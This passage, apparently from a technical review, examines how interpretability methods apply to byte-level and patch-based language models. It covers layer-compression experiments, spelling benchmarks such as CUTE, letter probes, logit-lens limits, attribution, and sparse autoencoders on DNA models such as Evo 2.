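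The result would support the idea that the model learns word representations if layers 21 to 27 did important work and could do it from the averages. But each byte also keeps everything the first 20 layers computed for it, and layer 28 can use all of it, so the good CUTE scores don't show that an average preserves spelling.

The obvious control is to skip layers 21 to 27 for the prompt, which means setting every $\Delta_j$ to zero. If performance were just as good, the averages would have added nothing the tasks needed. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

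Wang and colleagues compressed only the prompt, so they may have disturbed computations that hardly affect the answer. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions in a text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. Layers in the second half mattered mainly for the prediction at their own position. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similarly weak late layers in most of the protein models it covers, so the pattern isn't limited to text.

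The mix of layer types also limits what the test can show. If the attention layer comes last in each block of four, as the published map for layer 24 suggests, then only one of layers 21 to 27 is an attention layer and the other six are recurrent.

Even if the averages carry the necessary information, the experiment doesn't show that it comes from the positions found in the copying test. The small model's losses determine the spans, and every byte in a span counts equally towards its average. If only the last byte of a four-byte span held the word, its activation would have a weight of just one quarter in the average. Using only the last activation of each span would test the boundary positions directly. Cutting the prompt into fixed groups of four bytes would show whether it matters where the spans begin and end.

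The twelve subword models that Busigin and Pinter examined assembled words in the first 6% to 30% of their layers. In a 28-layer network, that would end by about layer 8, well before the range that tolerates compression. A byte model may need longer because it starts with more pieces, but the compression experiment gives only a rough upper limit. If the model makes use of the averages, it has probably combined the letters by layer 20, but it could have done so at layer 3 or layer 18. The damage from compressing earlier ranges doesn't narrow this down, because early layers may need separate bytes for many other reasons.

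### Was the subword model a fair control?

Wang and colleagues argue that the subword model's losses show that the byte model's tolerance is specific to byte models, not common to all networks. But the two models averaged very different amounts of text. Both used spans of about four units. Four bytes is shorter than many English words, while four tokens contain about 18 bytes, or roughly three words.

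Averaging three words loses information about which word is which, even if the model represents each one perfectly. A fairer comparison would also average about 18 bytes at a time in the byte model. If performance then fell as it did in the subword model, span length would explain the original difference.

A second difference is that the byte model, unlike the subword model, was trained on averages. For the first 24,000 of its 80,000 updates, all of its layers ran on a sequence with one averaged vector for every four bytes. The intervention later ran seven of those layers at almost the same resolution.

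An experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that much of what a model learns from averages survives a later phase of ordinary training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter subword model first on averages and then on single tokens, reaching a final loss of 2.676. When they reset the input and output tables between the two phases, the final loss rose to 2.938, worse than the 2.808 of a model that had never trained on averages. They take this as support for their view that the layers depend on keeping the same representations across both phases. The experiment doesn't show that such models tolerate averaging in their late layers, and they ran each condition only once.

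The two differences may also explain why the subword model did not tolerate late compression, even though late layers matter little for later positions in Llama. It may have failed because the answer's first token depends on the last span of the prompt, where one average represents several words. Repeating the intervention on byte models that were never trained on averages, such as those Wang and colleagues trained for their scaling experiments, would help to separate these explanations.

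### Easy bytes and hard bytes

Wang and colleagues also compared how the two models' losses vary across a text. They measured the loss in bits per byte and divided each subword token's loss equally among its bytes.

| Model | Bytes costing under 0.1 bits | Bytes costing over 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Byte model, 1 billion parameters | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Subword model, 1 billion parameters | 16.3% | 2.4% |
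| Byte Latent Transformer, 1 billion parameters | 59.2% | 6.6% |
| Two-stage H-Net | 56.2% | 7.5% |

The byte model thus has almost no loss on more than half of all bytes and a high loss on a few. Some of the contrast with the subword model arises because the measure divides each token's loss evenly among its bytes. Suppose both models have a total loss of 8 bits on "cats". The subword model's loss counts as 2 bits for each letter. The byte model's loss might be 7 bits on the *c*, 0.9 on the *a*, 0.08 on the *t* and 0.02 on the *s*, which puts half of the letters under 0.1.

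To check how much this explains, Wang and colleagues averaged the byte model's losses within the spans that a subword tokenizer would use. The distribution of these averages closely matched the subword model's loss distribution. Averaging over fixed groups of four bytes, close to the tokenizer's average token length, gave a worse match. So the position of the boundaries matters as well as the group length, because tokens tend to combine a hard-to-predict byte with the easy ones that follow.

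Wang and colleagues describe the hard bytes as concentrated near the boundaries of structures that the model has learned. The spans in their intervention aren't independent evidence for this, because they begin at hard bytes by definition. The table also shows that the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net, which group their bytes explicitly, have almost the same distribution of losses as the flat model. Since the distribution hardly changes between such different designs, it probably reflects how predictable the text is, and is weak evidence of where any of them assembles words.

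The distribution is still useful for planning an intervention. A byte model with only 200 million parameters chose the same next byte as the large model 90.6% of the time. After "Pari", almost any byte model will write *s*, even if an intervention has changed its representation of France. An experimenter should therefore measure the effect at the first letter of an answer, where the next byte is less predictable.

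### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would replace the activation at the end of one word with the activation from the end of another. A first version could use Wang and colleagues' material, in which "birds" and "waves" occur in the same phrase, have the same length and end in the same letter. If the model copies words from their last bytes, putting the activation from the end of "waves" at the end of "birds" should make the model predict a *w* where the copy of "birds" begins.

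This would show whether the model uses the positions where attention gathers, but not whether those positions hold a word's meaning. The prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Greece is" could test that. They line up byte for byte because "France" and "Greece" both have six letters, and both names end in "ce". The experimenter would copy the activation at the last *e* of "Greece" into the "France" prompt after a given layer and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Athens". Repeating this for each layer would show after which layer that one activation is enough to identify the country.

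The hash rows need a separate check because "France" and "Greece" end in the same letter, but their last five bytes, "rance" and "reece", select different rows. If swapping the vectors before the first layer changes the answer, the hash lookup has identified the country before any layer runs. Using a model trained without hash rows would rule this out.

A failed swap would be harder to interpret, because later positions can also use the earlier letters of "France". When Busigin and Pinter replaced the activations of all the middle pieces of a five-piece word in a subword model, its match with the whole word fell by up to 21%, more than the sum of the effects of replacing each piece separately. A six-letter word has four middle letters that could pass on information in the same way. The experimenter should also swap the activations of all six letters and compare the two effects.

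Further controls could use random vectors of the same size, as Feng and Steinhardt did, or swaps at a middle letter. The test would need many pairs of words and several kinds of question. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that the results of such swaps depend on the prompts, on how much the experimenter replaces at once, and on the measure of success. If swapping in the last byte's activation consistently produced the other country's capital and the controls didn't, the byte model would pass the fourth test for those words. The layer where the effect first appeared would then be the best available estimate of where the model assembles them.

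## How much spelling survives once bytes are pooled into patches?

A patch-based model runs most of its layers on patch vectors, so those layers can use the letters of "cats" only if the patch vector encodes them. An auditor who wants to explain why a model treats "cats" and "cast" differently, or why it overlooks a typo, needs to know whether it does. If it doesn't, the model can process spelling only in the small byte-level parts around the global model.

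Most of the evidence is behavioural. Researchers ask models to spell and edit words, then have to interpret the wrong answers.

### The CUTE benchmark

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests models on 14 simple tasks, most of which require knowing every character in a word. *StochasTok* (2025), a paper on making subword models better at spelling, lists a sample question for each type of task. In one, the model must add "b" after every "e" in "there", giving "thebreb". Other tasks are to spell out a word, to say whether it contains a given letter, and to delete, replace or swap letters.

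Most letter tasks have a word-level version, such as adding "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue". If a model can do the word version but not the letter version, it has understood the instruction, so its difficulty must be with the letters. Edman and colleagues found this pattern in subword models of 7 to 132 billion parameters, which spelled common words very well but edited their letters badly. Command-R+, with 104 billion parameters, scored 72.8 points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words.

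### Two published averages

Pagnoni and colleagues report an average of 54.1% on CUTE for the 8-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), against 27.5% for a Llama 3 model trained on the same data. The comparison understates Llama's ability. Llama scored 0.0% on whether a word contains a letter, a yes-or-no question where guessing gives 50%, so it can't have been answering in the expected form. Pagnoni and colleagues acknowledge that subword models might do better with other prompts.

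BLT's scores on the individual tasks are more informative than its average.

| Operation | BLT, on letters | BLT, on words |
|---|---|---|
| Contains | 55.9% | 73.5% |
| Insert | 7.6% | 31.2% |
| Delete | 35.9% | 56.1% |
| Replace | 48.7% | 72.8% |
| Swap | 11.5% | 21.0% |

BLT also spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, so their letters are clearly available somewhere in the model. They may not be in the patch vectors, though, because BLT's decoder receives the bytes directly and could copy them. We also can't conclude from the low editing scores that pooling lost the letters, since BLT did poorly on several of the word versions too.

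Bolmo, the byte model converted from Olmo 3, averages 78.6%, compared with 72.9% for its subword counterpart. Training on similar exercises probably raised both scores considerably. Minixhofer and colleagues added 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises, separate from the test questions, to Bolmo's training mix, and trained a copy of Olmo 3 further on the same mix for comparison. They write that Bolmo greatly outperforms the original Olmo 3 on character tasks, which suggests that 72.9% is the copy's score. If so, a subword model came within six points of Bolmo after similar training.

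Flat byte models do far better. After fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' byte models scored over 99% at swapping letters, while their subword models reached at most 18%. But the byte models differ from BLT and Bolmo in training as well as design, so the scores can't be compared directly.

### Swapping modules between bytes and words

In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, a September 2026 preprint, Edman and Fraser compared a series of models trained from scratch that differ mainly in which parts run on every byte and which run once per word.

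Edman and Fraser write $C$ for an attention or feed-forward module that runs on every byte ("character-level") and $W$ for one that runs only at positions chosen by the spaces between words. A subscript $a$ or $f$ shows which kind it is, and an exponent repeats a pattern. An ordinary byte transformer with 12 layers is $(C_aC_f)^{12}$. A patch-style model with ten word-level layers in the middle is

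$$(C_aC_f)^1\,(W_aW_f)^{10}\,(C_aC_f)^1$$

A word-level module updates the vectors at its chosen positions and leaves the others unchanged, so the last layer can still attend to every byte's vector.

The 12-layer models have about 100 million parameters and were trained on one billion words of text. The 24-layer models have about 400 million parameters and were trained on four billion words. Edman and Fraser then trained the models further on two datasets, both with exercises covering 12 of CUTE's 14 tasks, at 500 examples per task. The Pure set contains only these exercises and is meant to show the best a design can do. The Diluted set is 1% exercises and 99% ordinary text, which is closer to normal fine-tuning.

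| 12-layer model | Modules | Pure | Diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All byte-level | $(C_aC_f)^{12}$ | 94.0% | 31.2% |
| Ten word-level layers | $(C_aC_f)^1(W_aW_f)^{10}(C_aC_f)^1$ | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| The same, with attention on every byte | $(C_aC_f)^1(C_aW_f)^{10}(C_aC_f)^1$ | 64.0% | 23.9% |
| The same, with feed-forward on every byte | $(C_aC_f)^1(W_aC_f)^{10}(C_aC_f)^1$ | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Subword | – | 35.5% | 23.1% |

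Edman and Fraser conclude that byte-level attention is the main source of the ability to manipulate characters. This makes sense because only attention can retrieve a letter from another position. To write "thebreb", a model has to attend to "there" repeatedly to find each next letter. Extra computation doesn't explain the result, since the two mixed models train at similar speeds, 1.31 and 1.43 times that of the all-byte model, yet one scored 64.0% and the other 1.4%. Attention doesn't account for everything, though, because the all-byte model scored 30 points higher than the better mixed model.

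The order of the layers mattered too. A model with one byte-level layer, then six word-level layers, then five more byte-level layers scored 78.5% on Pure. With five byte-level layers first and one last, it scored 16.6%. Edman and Fraser suggest that access to single letters helps most in later layers because those layers do the task-specific work. On the Diluted set, though, the second arrangement scored slightly higher, 27.4% to 23.0%.

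### Larger models catch up on Pure

With 24 layers, every patch-style design scored between 87.5% and 96.3% on Pure, close to the all-byte model's 97.5% and far above the subword model's 46.4%.

The smaller model that scored 16.6% has a larger counterpart that scored 91.4%. Both have five byte-level layers first and one last, but the larger model has 18 word-level layers between them instead of six. It does a greater share of its processing at word level and still edits letters far better, so word-level processing can't have been an absolute barrier in the smaller model. The larger model also has wider vectors and was trained on four times as much text, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences raised the score.

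On Diluted, the designs remain far apart.

| 24-layer model | Pure | Diluted |
|---|---|---|
| All byte-level | 97.5% | 55.8% |
| 5 byte-level layers, 18 word-level, 1 byte-level | 91.4% | 38.7% |
| Byte-level and word-level layers interleaved, 18 word-level | 91.8% | 44.3% |
| 1 byte-level layer, 18 word-level, 5 byte-level | 92.0% | 17.8% |
| Subword | 46.4% | 33.1% |

Edman and Fraser consider the design that scored 17.8% the closest to BLT and Bolmo. This design can learn the tasks when it trains only on them, but it does worse than a subword model when they are mixed into ordinary text.

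Edman and Fraser recommend interleaving the two kinds of layer for anyone who wants the speed of a patch-style model, partly because the interleaved design gained 55.4 points between the two sizes, averaged over both sets. But the scores of the small interleaved model and the small middle-layer model are swapped between their main table and their appendix. If the appendix is right, the gain is about 42 points.

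The experiments cover only English text cut at spaces, and models far smaller than BLT's largest. Each design has one score per set, with no repeated runs to show how much scores vary. The word-level layers work on the vectors at selected positions, so the results may not carry over to BLT, which pools all of a patch's bytes through cross-attention.

### Missing letters or a failed task?

The model with ten word-level layers scored 0.0%, but it evidently never learned to answer in the required form, so the score doesn't prove that pooling destroys spelling. It also scored zero on the yes-or-no questions, where answering "yes" every time should get a good share right. It still worked as a language model. After training on the Diluted set, it averaged 39.8% on three general benchmarks, against 41.2% for the all-byte model.

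The model with eight word-level layers shows even more clearly that a model can fail spelling tasks while still having access to a word's letters. On Pure, it spelled words out correctly only 8.6% of the time and scored 0.0% on whether a word contains a letter. Yet it inserted letters correctly 76.1% of the time, which it couldn't have done without access to the letters of the word.

The same model replaced letters correctly 71.5% of the time but whole words only 1.9%, the reverse of the usual pattern in subword models. Edman and Fraser point out that a byte model has to perform a word-level task as a series of byte-level operations. The word task therefore isn't an easier version of the letter task, and failing it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the instruction.

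A high CUTE score is good evidence that a model can somehow access spelling, but a low score is weak evidence that the spelling has been lost. Finding the vector that holds the spelling requires a probe or an intervention.

### Spelling inside token embeddings

In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) probed subword models for spelling. They trained classifiers to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a particular letter. Half of the examples contained the letter, and related forms of a word never appeared in both the training and the test data. The classifiers' F1 score was 93.70 with embeddings from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and 48.36 with random vectors.

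Some of this knowledge comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a row that marks a token as an adverb strongly hints that it contains a "y". Kaushal and Mahowald found that such regularities explain only part of the result. They suggest that models also learn from seeing related strings tokenized in different ways.

A model may know that "there" contains an "h" without knowing where the "h" goes. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested whether four models of about seven billion parameters could identify the letter at each position in a token. A probe on the embeddings of the three models with larger vocabularies identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. The models themselves spelled much better than the probe did, with Llama3-8B getting 94.41% of tokens entirely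 right.

The probe recovered the missing letters deeper in the network. In Llama3-8B, its accuracy jumped just before the halfway point. Hiraoka and Inui took the activations from the position just before each letter, so the jump may partly reflect the model predicting that letter. Even so, an auditor who checked only the embedding table would have underestimated how much spelling the model could produce.

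Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated what a model stores with a word from what it computes when asked. They put each word in a sentence that contains no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and probed the activations at the word's tokens. In all 16 models they tested, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the probe recovered the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter better than simple predictors based on facts such as word length. About 70% of that advantage was already in the embeddings.

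When the prompt asked for the letter, a second signal appeared in the later layers at the answer position, and it was stronger in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the answer position held less information about the last letter than the word's own tokens did, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it held more. So a small model can store a letter and still fail to carry it to the answer position. Acharya and colleagues ran no interventions and make no claim about whether the models use either signal.

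Subword models can also find spelling easier when their input isn't merged into multi-byte pieces. Edman and Fraser cite a finding from *EXECUTE* (2025), the multilingual version of CUTE, that subword models score close to 100% in Amharic despite having seen very little of it. They suggest this is probably because the tokenizers have no merged pieces for the Amharic script, so the models receive the text as single bytes.

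### Checking what passes into a patch

For an auditor, the main advantage of a patch-based model is that it converts letters into a patch vector through a known step. The auditor can change one byte, turning "cats" into "cuts", and measure how the patch vector changes. In a subword model, the same edit replaces one embedding row with another, or with several, and there is no earlier stage to compare them with. The spelling information in those rows built up over the whole of training.

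Pooling bytes into patches removes most of the advantage. Like a token's embedding row, a patch vector doesn't explicitly list its letters, and they may be just as hard for the global model to recover. The subword results also give reason not to rely on a single failed probe, because letters that are hard to find in an early vector can become easy to find in a later one.

One could test directly whether patch vectors retain spelling by training Kaushal and Mahowald's letter probe on BLT's patch vectors, with an untrained encoder as the control. If the probe did much better on the trained encoder, training would have made the letters easier to recover from the patch vectors. To test whether the global model uses those letters, one could remove the letter information from the vectors, leave the decoder's direct access to the bytes intact, and run CUTE again. If BLT still scored 99.9% on spelling,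 the letters would be bypassing the global model, and the score would not be evidence of what the patch vectors contain. Neither Pagnoni and colleagues nor Edman and Fraser report such a test.

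## Which interpretability tools still work without a vocabulary?

Most interpretability tools operate on activations, which every language model has, so probes, activation swaps and sparse autoencoders need few changes to run on a byte-level model. The logit lens is affected most because it translates activations into vocabulary tokens. Several methods could replace it, but researchers have tried only some of them on models without a tokenizer, mostly small networks or DNA models.

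### One activation, two readouts

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped computing at a given layer. Barez and colleagues point out that this assumes the activation is already in the format that the output layer expects. Activations in early layers often aren't, so *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, applies the lens only to the last ten layers. Byte models would have the same problem, and another because they lack a vocabulary.

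In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2 7B translate the French word *porte* ("door") into Hindi, where the word is दरवाज़ा (*darwaza*). Between layers 20 and 29, the lens showed Latin-letter fragments such as "aza" and "w" before the Hindi script appeared. They conclude that models often represent a word in romanised form before producing it in its native script.

A search on 5 December 2026 of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that applies the lens to a byte-level model. But UTF-8 sets a limit on how much the top-ranked item could show for the same translation.

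| What the activation points to | Subword model | Byte model, at the start of the word |
|---|---|---|
| *darwaza* in Latin letters | Fragments such as "aza" and "w", as observed | "d" |
| The English word "door" | "door", if the vocabulary lists it | "d" |
| The Hindi word in its own script | A piece of the word | The byte E0 |

The byte readout can't distinguish romanised Hindi from English here, so it couldn't have supported the study's conclusion. The byte E0 is even less informative, because it begins every character in a range of 2,048 positions that includes Hindi, Tamil, Thai and Tibetan. The next byte, A4, narrows this to 64 positions, and only the third, A6, identifies the letter द. A byte model therefore needs three correct predictions to produce one letter of the answer.

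The rest of the word may still be present in the activation. If an activation has 4,096 numbers and the output matrix has one row for each of 256 byte values, the scores can depend on at most 256 independent directions in the activation. The other 3,840 or more have no effect on the ranking (leaving aside the final normalisation step), so the lens can't show anything the model stores there. A subword model with tens of thousands of output rows needn't have any directions that the lens misses.

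An output layer can be well suited to choosing the next byte and still reveal very little about the word. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found that an extra copying mechanism brought no gain in a byte-level model, and attributed this to the model's full-rank output layer, which can score all the byte values independently.

A refinement called the tuned lens would have the same problem. It trains a small adjustment for each layer so that intermediate activations match the model's final predictions more closely, but in a byte model those predictions are still bytes.

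Patch vectors can't be read directly as bytes. In the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net, the global model's output affects the next byte only after passing through a local decoder. Multiplying a patch vector by the decoder's output matrix would skip the layers that use the vector to predict bytes, and the vector and matrix may not have matching dimensions.

### Letting the model spell out the answer

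To read a patch vector from an intermediate layer of the global model, an experimenter could pass it directly to the local decoder, skipping the remaining global layers, and have the local decoder generate several bytes. If the vector represented the next word, the decoder might spell it out. However, the decoder also receives the preceding bytes directly, so it could complete "Pari" with *s* whatever the patch vector contained. Repeating the test with an average patch vector would show which letters depend on the original vector.

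Flat byte models have no local decoder, but Patchscopes, which has a model express an inserted activation in words, could do a similar job. It is hard to choose where to insert the activation, because the placeholder word in the prompt occupies several byte positions. Replacing only the last one would leave the other letters in the prompt, where they could influence the answer. There seems to be no published trial of either method on a byte model.

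Both methods work better if the experimenter scores whole strings. For an inserted activation $h$ and a candidate word with bytes $b_1,\ldots,b_m$, the score is

$$\log P(b_1,\ldots,b_m \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p(b_k \mid b_1,\ldots,b_{k-1}, h)$$

This can separate "Paris" from "Prague", which share a first byte. It requires a list of candidates, so the auditor has to supply part of the vocabulary the model lacks.

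Activation swaps need the same care in scoring. In an illustration from Saji and colleagues, the experimenter takes activations from prompts about an elephant and inserts them into a prompt that asks for "sun" in Hindi. If the swap begins at any layer from 0 to 15, the answer becomes the Hindi for "elephant". The same swap is possible in a byte model, but the Hindi words हाथी ("elephant") and सूरज ("sun") both begin with the bytes E0 A4 and first differ at the third byte. An experimenter who checked only the first byte would see no effect, even if the swap had changed the answer.

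### Probes with word labels

An auditor can choose the labels for a probe. For example, they could train a classifier on the activation at the last byte of each word, with several thousand common words as the possible labels. It would output a ranked list of words, much like a logit lens does. A logit lens, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, maps activations to the model's own vocabulary, while a probe has to learn its mapping.

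Spelling would make this probe hard to interpret, because it could identify "sofa" perfectly even if the model stored only the word's letters. A stricter test would use labels that group differently spelled words by meaning. For example, the auditor could train the probe to recognise furniture from "sofa" and "table", then check whether it also classifies "couch" as furniture. So far, most probes of byte-level models have tested for grammar, word boundaries and sentiment, so they don't show how well this would work.

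### Patterns that recur in the activations

*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025, preprint) proposes three methods for finding activation patterns that recur whenever the same thing occurs in the input.

The method for small networks resembles byte-pair encoding applied to activations. It sorts each unit's activation into a few levels, writes the network's state at each step as a string of level numbers, and repeatedly merges strings that often occur together. This produces a dictionary of recurring sequences of states.

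For larger networks, Wu and colleagues average the activations at every occurrence of a known item, such as the word "cheese". They keep the units $C$ that stay close to their average each time, and count a new activation $h$ as a match if

$$\frac{\lVert h_C - \bar{h}_C\rVert^2}{d} \le \Delta$$

where $\bar{h}_C$ is the average over those units, $d$ is the number of units and $\Delta$ is the largest deviation seen in training. When no labels exist, a third method learns a dictionary of vectors such that each activation points in nearly the same direction as one entry.

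None of these methods needs a vocabulary, and Wu and colleagues tested the first on recurrent networks that read single characters. The networks learned artificial sequences in which "ABCD" appeared among other letters. A lookup table from states to inputs identified the inputs in new sequences without error. Replacing a network's state also changed its predictions as expected. For example, giving it the state that normally follows B and the input C made it predict D.

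That is an intervention with a specific predicted result, so it goes further than a probe. But "ABCD" is a meaningless pattern, and the networks had only a handful of symbols to learn. The experiments on real language used LLaMA-3, which has a tokenizer. To use the averaging method on a byte model, someone would also have to choose which of the six letters of "cheese" to average over. Wu and colleagues warn that averaging can fail when a network represents the same item differently in different contexts, and activations at different letters of a word would add to that variation.

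### Credit spread over letters

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input, or each component of the model, contributed to an output. The simplest version for components relies on a property that Zhang and colleagues describe. The vector at each position is a running sum, to which every layer adds its own output. If $w_v$ is the output row for item $v$, $x^0$ the initial vector and $\Delta h_\ell$ what layer $\ell$ adds, then, ignoring normalisation,

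$$\text{score}(v) = w_v \cdot x^0 + \sum_{\ell} w_v \cdot \Delta h_\ell$$

Each term in the sum is one layer's contribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this decomposition direct logit attribution. It works as usual in a flat byte model, except that $v$ is a byte, so it measures a layer's contribution to predicting *P* rather than "Paris". In a patch-based model, the sum no longer cleanly separates the global layers' contributions, because the local decoder transforms their output before the prediction.

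Attribution to the input changes more. A common score multiplies the vector at each position by the gradient of the output, which estimates how the output would change if that vector shrank. A subword model assigns one score to "France" if the word is a single token, but a byte model assigns six. Take these invented scores for a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France:

| F | r | a | n | c | e | Sum |
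|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Suppose each letter of "capital" scores 0.10. Each score is small next to that of the *e* in "France", but together they total 0.70, nearly as much as the whole country name. If the auditor had added up only "Fran", the total would have been 0.35, and "capital" would have looked twice as important as the country. The auditor therefore has to choose the spans before interpreting the scores, whereas in a subword model the tokenizer has already chosen them. Patches could serve as spans, but they can contain half a word or several words.

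Adding up scores is also unreliable when each score comes from damaging one letter. A reader can still recognise "Fronce" or "Frence" as "France", and a good byte model may too. Each test could then show almost no effect, even though changing all the letters would remove the country from the question. So the auditor has to change the whole span at once.

Circuit tracing extends attribution from individual components to the connections between them, which makes sequence length a serious problem. At about four bytes per token, a prompt of 250 tokens becomes about 1,000 bytes, and the number of pairs of positions that each attention head could connect rises about sixteenfold, from 31,125 to 499,500. Many of these connections may only assemble letters. The analyst must also choose which output bytes to trace, because Wang and colleagues found that many bytes are nearly certain, which leaves little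 to attribute.

### Sparse autoencoders

Zhang and colleagues explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, because a network represents more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a small network that re-expresses an activation $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation as $\hat{h}$. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives a standard training loss:

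$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises large values in $z$, which encourages the SAE to use few features at a time. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Nothing in this loss refers to a vocabulary. Researchers label the features afterwards by collecting the inputs that activate each one most strongly and looking for what they have in common, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. The same procedure would work on bytes, but the examples would be harder to read. A feature active on the last letter of "France" might represent the country, or it might respond to any word ending in "ce". Checking it on "niece" and on "Paris is the capital of" would help distinguish these possibilities.

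SAEs for language models are normally trained on individual token activations. On bytes, the same text would provide about four times as many activations, most of them from the middle of words, and the SAE might use many of its features for letter patterns. Training it only on the last byte of each word, or on patch vectors, could reduce this, but researchers would have to assume in advance where the useful representations are.

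Two searches on 5 December 2026, again of preprints from 2025 onwards, found no SAE trained on a byte-level text model. They didn't cover the wider web or earlier work, so they show at most that such an SAE is missing or hard to find.

### Features in models of DNA

Evidence that SAEs can work without a tokenizer comes from models that read DNA. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, reads DNA one nucleotide at a time. It encodes each nucleotide's letter (A, C, G or T) as its UTF-8 byte value, according to *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints*, so its input format is that of a byte-level model. Evo 2 appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and later in *Nature*, according to the Arc Institute's project update, *Evo 2*.

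*Interpreting Evo 2*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an SAE trained on layer 26 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The SAE uses a design called BatchTopK, which keeps the $kB$ strongest feature activations across a batch of $B$ positions and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising large values. With $k=2$ and four positions, it keeps eight activations in total, so one position might use five features and another only one.

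Half the training data came from genomes of organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and half from genomes of organisms whose cells don't. Some of the resulting features matched stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and others matched common shapes in the proteins themselves, such as helices. No single nucleotide indicates either a coding region or a protein's shape, so the model must have combined many positions to represent them.

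Layer 26 is later than the layers Goodfire usually studies in language models. Goodfire suggests that a model with so few possible outputs needs fewer layers at the end to choose among them. If so, auditors of byte-level text models might also find the best features in late layers. But Evo 2 may be unusual. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* independently found layer 26 the most useful, with a stark drop in deeper layers. It suggests that Evo 2's architecture may explain the drop, which did not appear in the other models it tested.

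In the preprint *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested one of the Evo 2 features on new data. Feature 19746 was supposed to detect prophages, which are virus genomes embedded in the DNA of bacteria. The test set had 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. Lindsey and colleagues scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The single feature scored 0.636 after they smoothed and filtered its signal. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680.

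This is a good average result for a feature that an SAE found without labels. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. An auditor who had checked only a few favourable genomes would have overestimated its reliability.

### Why DNA is easier to check

Public databases mark the start and end of many genes and other elements, so researchers can compare a feature with an annotation nucleotide by nucleotide and count the hits and misses. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) did this for an SAE with 8,192 features, trained on a small model that also reads single nucleotides. The annotations were known binding sites on human chromosome 14, which are places where proteins attach to switch genes on or off. The annotation also fixes the span, so nobody has to choose one after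 seeing the scores.

Text has no equivalent catalogue of meanings. A dictionary can help locate the word "bank", but it doesn't specify which representation a model should form there. Many DNA annotations also cover hundreds or thousands of nucleotides, so a feature that starts a few positions late can still score well, while the same delay in a five-letter word could put the feature in the next word.

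The annotations are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions outside the known prophages that at least two models had flagged, and judged 22 of them likely to be real prophages. Correctly detecting those 22 would have lowered a feature's score. *SAE-RNA* (2025), which applied an SAE to a model of RNA, cautions that matching known structures doesn't yet make a feature a biological concept, and that the features may depend on the SAE's settings.

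Goodfire reports early signs that changing Evo 2's features can steer what the model generates, but says this is considerably more complex than steering a language model. The Evo 2 features do well on the tests of finding a representation and making it readable, but they have not yet passed the fourth test.

### Codons in a DNA version of H-Net

In the preprint *dnaHNet*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) trained H-Nets of up to 1 billion parameters on genomes of bacteria and similar organisms. In protein-coding DNA, each group of three nucleotides, called a codon, usually specifies one building block of the protein. Shah and colleagues measured where a two-stage model placed boundaries in five stretches of one bacterium's genome.

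| Position in the codon | Share with a first-stage boundary |
|---|---|
| First | 6.5% |
| Second | 42.6% |
| Third | 58.4% |

If the boundaries ignored codons, they would have fallen on about 36% of the nucleotides at each codon position, so the model clearly follows codon structure. Shah and colleagues' claim that it discovered this without supervision is only partly true, because they set the target length of first-stage patches to three nucleotides to match the length of a codon. That target doesn't determine where the boundaries go, so the model did learn its preference for the second and third positions in training.

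The boundaries still don't isolate codons neatly, since many fall after the second nucleotide. They could also mark places where prediction is hard, as H-Net's boundaries in text seem to. The third nucleotide of a codon can often change without affecting the protein, which probably makes it harder to predict than the other two and would explain the boundaries after the second. Training with a target of four or five would show whether the boundaries keep the same spacing when the target no longer matches it.

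The second stage groups the patches from the first. It placed boundaries at 81.3% of the candidate positions in start codons, where genes begin, compared with 48.4% in coding regions generally. This pattern in the boundary counts could not have been seen in the raw letters without the annotations.

### Byte probabilities from a subword model

Researchers can also compare subword and byte-level models by using the method of Phan and colleagues to compute exact byte probabilities from the subword model. The method adds up the probabilities of every way the tokenizer could produce text that starts with the given bytes.

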